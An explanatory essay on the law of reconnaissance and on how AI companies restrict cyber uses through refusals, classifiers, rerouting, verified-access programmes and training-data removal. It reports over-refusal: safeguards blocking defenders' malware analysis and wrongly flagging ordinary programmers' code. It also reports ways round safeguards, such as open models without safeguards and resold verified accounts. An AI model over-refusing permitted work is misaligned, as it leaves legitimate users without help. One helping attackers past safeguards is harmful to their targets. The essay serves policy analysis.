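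The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not define "without authorisation", so courts have had to interpret the phrase. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant had not broken this law when he took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, even though his reason for doing so was improper.

Reading public records is usually lawful for a similar reason. A domain registry publishes its records for anyone to consult, so people can read them with the registry's consent and without connecting to the target's machines. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), an American appeals court ruled at a preliminary stage that collecting data from public web pages probably was not access without authorisation. Privacy law or a website's terms can still restrict what people do with the data.

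Probing sends traffic to somebody else's machine, so the owner's consent matters. A public website's owner consents to ordinary visits, but not to a stranger trying passwords. A port scan is harder to classify. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia found that a scan that did no damage had not broken American computer crime law, but other courts do not have to follow that ruling. The British hacking offence depends on intent and does not require success, so a scan by somebody who means to break in could be a crime even if it finds nothing. Both countries also punish damage to systems, and some probes can crash older ones.

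A client can give permission to test only the systems it controls. If a model wrongly assigns an IP range to the client and a tester scans it, the client's consent does not apply. The tester would probably not have committed a crime, since British law requires knowledge and American law requires intent, but the real owner could still complain or sue. Such mistakes therefore create a legal risk for honest testers that hardly matters to attackers, who already lack permission.

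Some researchers look for security flaws without the system owner's permission, intending to report what they find. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. The policy does not protect researchers from private lawsuits. Parliament passed Britain's Computer Misuse Act without an exception for such research.

AI companies' rules can be stricter than the law. OpenAI prohibits dual-use work by anyone who means harm, lacks permission or goes beyond the permission they have. Someone who asks ChatGPT about public records in order to plan a theft breaks OpenAI's rules, even if looking up the records is legal.

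### Refusing, blocking and watching

The oldest safeguard is to train the model to refuse. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords. This works when the wording of a request makes the harm obvious, so it does little to stop an attacker who asks about a company's mail servers.

Companies have added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass and block some of them. Anthropic has described how the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

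- **Prohibited use**, such as writing malware, which Anthropic means to block entirely.
- **High-risk dual use**, which includes penetration testing, bug bounties and breaking into systems. Anthropic expects to block this until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual use**, which it often allows.
- **Benign use**, such as fixing known flaws and general network administration.

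Anthropic includes reconnaissance in the third category. It lists open-source intelligence, including "identifying systems, networks, or people", along with scanning publicly accessible systems and listing their services. It does not consider these activities highly concerning, but it blocks a large share of such requests as a safety margin against missing something worse. It widened this margin for Fable 5 compared with earlier models.

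Anthropic's classification treats looking up a record and scanning a machine alike, although the law may treat them differently. Penetration tests are in the high-risk category, but they begin with reconnaissance, which is in the low-risk one. Anthropic does not explain which category applies to hired testers during that first stage.

A classifier cannot separate people who send identical requests. Suppose 1,000 people use the same words to ask for a list of a company's exposed systems, and ten of them are thieves. If the classifier blocks every request, it stops the ten thieves and 990 other people. If it blocks 30% at random, it stops about three thieves and 297 others. Either way, 99% of the people it blocks are innocent. Classifiers can do better in practice because real requests vary more and the rest of a conversation may reveal the user's purpose. They should do best when somebody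 moves from reconnaissance to an attack.

A company can pass a request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, went to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI listed "high-scale scanning" among techniques that serve both defence and attack. A weaker model could still answer many questions about public records, so rerouting probably hindered reconnaissance less than it hindered the writing of attack code.

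Both methods also affect people who are not doing security work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, collected dozens of complaints from programmers who said OpenAI's system had wrongly flagged their work. One reported trigger was code that interprets network protocols, which can resemble reconnaissance. The complaints don't show what share of requests OpenAI flagged, though OpenAI expected it to be very small.

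Monitoring covers activity across multiple requests. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers who build on its most capable security models can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer has not given each of its users an identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so one person's scanning could interrupt everybody's work. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal.

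A pattern of activity can make harmless requests look suspicious. In one case that OpenAI described, involving Korean-language malware, users asked for help with browser extensions, a sample privacy policy and a cryptocurrency wallet, which many ordinary programmers also need. OpenAI judged the requests by the operation they belonged to, disabled the accounts and passed technical traces to its partners. But an investigation takes time, so a ban may come after the attacker has the answers. This delay is especially harmful with reconnaissance, because the attacker keeps any list of addresses obtained before the ban.

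### Verified access for defenders

If a request doesn't show who may make it, a company can check the person instead. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak both relax some safeguards for approved users. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives selected organisations a specialised model. As of late 2026, they offered the following access:

| Programme and level | Who can get it | Work it is meant for |
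|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
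| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing attack code |
| Google DeepMind: Fairwind | Selected organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, authorised attack simulations |

None of the three programmes' descriptions mentions reconnaissance. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow penetration testing at their higher levels, and NIST's guide lists discovery as a phase of penetration testing, so those levels presumably cover a hired tester's reconnaissance. The hospital's own network manager is harder to place. Mapping one's own systems is defensive, but neither company lists it among the uses of its lower level. The manager may not need special access, since Anthropic treats network administration as benign, but the safety margin could still block the work.

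Google's programme is further from reconnaissance because it concentrates on software flaws. Flynn (2026) announced it in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with more than 650 partners. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms come first. Google checks applicants' backgrounds, and partners may give the model only to their internal security teams. A small water company could have trouble joining, although any Google Cloud customer can use Google's code-repair tool with ordinary models.

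Anthropic has the most detailed published evidence requirements. Applicants for Red Team Access must attest to background checks and controls on their devices and accounts. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, for example. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with suitable certificates and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team Access decisions. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

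These checks establish who the applicant is, but permission to test depends on the target. An approved firm that tests 200 clients a year has 200 separate permissions, each for particular systems and dates, and Anthropic cannot tell from the firm's approval whether one of them covers today's target. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Work on behalf of customers requires separate approval from Anthropic, which covers the service rather than each client. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and warns that membership does not itself authorise anything else.

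OpenAI's advice to developers comes closer to checking permission for each target. If an agent can take sensitive actions, OpenAI advises the developer to compare every proposed action with the approved scope, block those outside it and ask a person about unclear cases. A program can do this reliably if the scope is a list of addresses. But the developer has to build the check, and if the list includes a stranger's machine by mistake, the check will let the agent scan it.

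Verification also gives the companies more to monitor. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, which it uses to look for misuse. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the abilities on. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says extra identification is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

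Independent testers can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but neither covers penetration testing, which both companies reserve for organisations. Daybreak Blue also leaves the standard safeguards in place on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent tester with a client's written permission may therefore get no more help from that model than an anonymous user.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

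Verification and bans don't work for open-weight models that people run themselves, so developers have to limit these models before release. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released version still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. The rest of Moonshot's new training evidently added much more hacking ability than the removal took away.

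The test does not measure reconnaissance separately. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the agent receives a program's source code, a working copy of it and a hint about the flaw, then has three attempts to take control of the program. The agent does not have to find out which organisation runs the program, what its address is, or whether a given machine belongs to the target. A model could therefore score 81% and still wrongly attribute half of a company's addresses to other organisations.

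The model might have lost less of its reconnaissance ability than the drop in the score suggests. Moonshot kept general coding tasks in the training, and a model needs mostly general skills to read a registration record or summarise a company's website. Removing those skills would make the model worse for everyone. But some of the removed material may have taught the model to interpret scan results. Moonshot could find out by giving both versions of the model the same reconnaissance task on a network whose owner has a full list of its machines.

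### Whether restrictions help

Critics argue that restrictions slow down people who follow the rules while attackers switch to open models. There is evidence for both claims. OpenAI accepts that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work". AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a case in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked a defender's request for Claude Code to analyse a malicious program that targeted Claude Code itself. A tester with a one-week contract also cannot wait two weeks for approval, though an approved firm would not have to apply again for the next job.

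Open models may offer no resistance. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, in July 2026, it helped with attack code and offensive operations "without pushback", according to The Decoder. It was far behind the leading American models on these tasks, but better than any other open-weight model at the time.

Criminals seem to be choosing open models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, part of a June 2026 report by the security company, describes a shift towards open-weight models without safeguards, including Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum users valued these models because they were private and reliable, and because no provider could cut off access in the middle of a job. One Russian-speaking user complained that OpenAI's GPT models had been "unusable for a long time now".

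Unlike the critics, ReliaQuest argues that imperfect safeguards are worth having if they push criminals towards weaker or less reliable models. In its announcement, ReliaQuest (2026) wrote that defenders "remain a step ahead", but the company sells defensive AI and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The forum posts are reasonable evidence that safeguards annoy some criminals, but they can't show how many attacks the safeguards prevented. People who complain about a model may also be less skilled than those who quietly use it. Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include spies and criminals who got Claude to do a great deal of work, so safeguards had not driven away all capable attackers.

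How much an attacker loses by switching to a weaker model depends on the task. A weaker model can probably summarise a registration record nearly as well as the best one, and a search engine is enough to find many public facts, so blocking simple questions like these gives defenders little protection. Picking out the important detail from thousands of lines of scan results is harder, and the practice tests suggest that agents often fail at it. An attacker using a weaker agent for that job may miss the one machine that would have provided a way into the network.

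The advantage is also temporary, because AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI accepts that such abilities will almost certainly spread around the world, and argues that defenders should use the lead while it lasts. Flynn calls this period an "adaptation window". The delay helps only organisations that use it, for example by finding and removing a forgotten server before attackers have a better model that could find it.

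Some researchers doubt that criminals gain much from AI. A peer-reviewed study described in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* found that criminals were experimenting with AI tools but getting no real benefit. If so, restrictions have less harm to prevent, though they could also partly explain the poor results. The study predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in autumn 2026, so its finding may be out of date.

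Restrictions can also make attacks more expensive. ReliaQuest found a seller offering accounts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's verified programmes, first for $140 and later for as much as $600, but could not confirm that the accounts were real. If they were, verification had failed and the buyers had more access than ordinary customers have. The price might deter a beginner, but it would matter little to a group that expects to steal millions.

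The companies have since begun making stolen accounts harder to use. Since October 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of Daybreak to have a physical security key, so someone who buys a stolen account would probably need the key as well as the password. Anthropic is introducing stricter login rules for Defense Access on 15 December. The rules also apply to honest members, and someone who loses every key and recovery code may never get back into their OpenAI account.

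Detection is the hardest benefit to weigh. A company can investigate attackers only while they use its models, as OpenAI did when it learned from CyberAv3ngers' questions which technologies interested the group. If strict blocking drives such a group to run a model on its own computers, the group loses some ability, but the company can no longer see what it is researching. For questions about public records, where a refusal barely hinders an attacker, a company might protect more people by answering, watching the account and warning likely targets. That would work only if somebody recognised the attacker in time, and in OpenAI's hacking cases this has usually required a tip.
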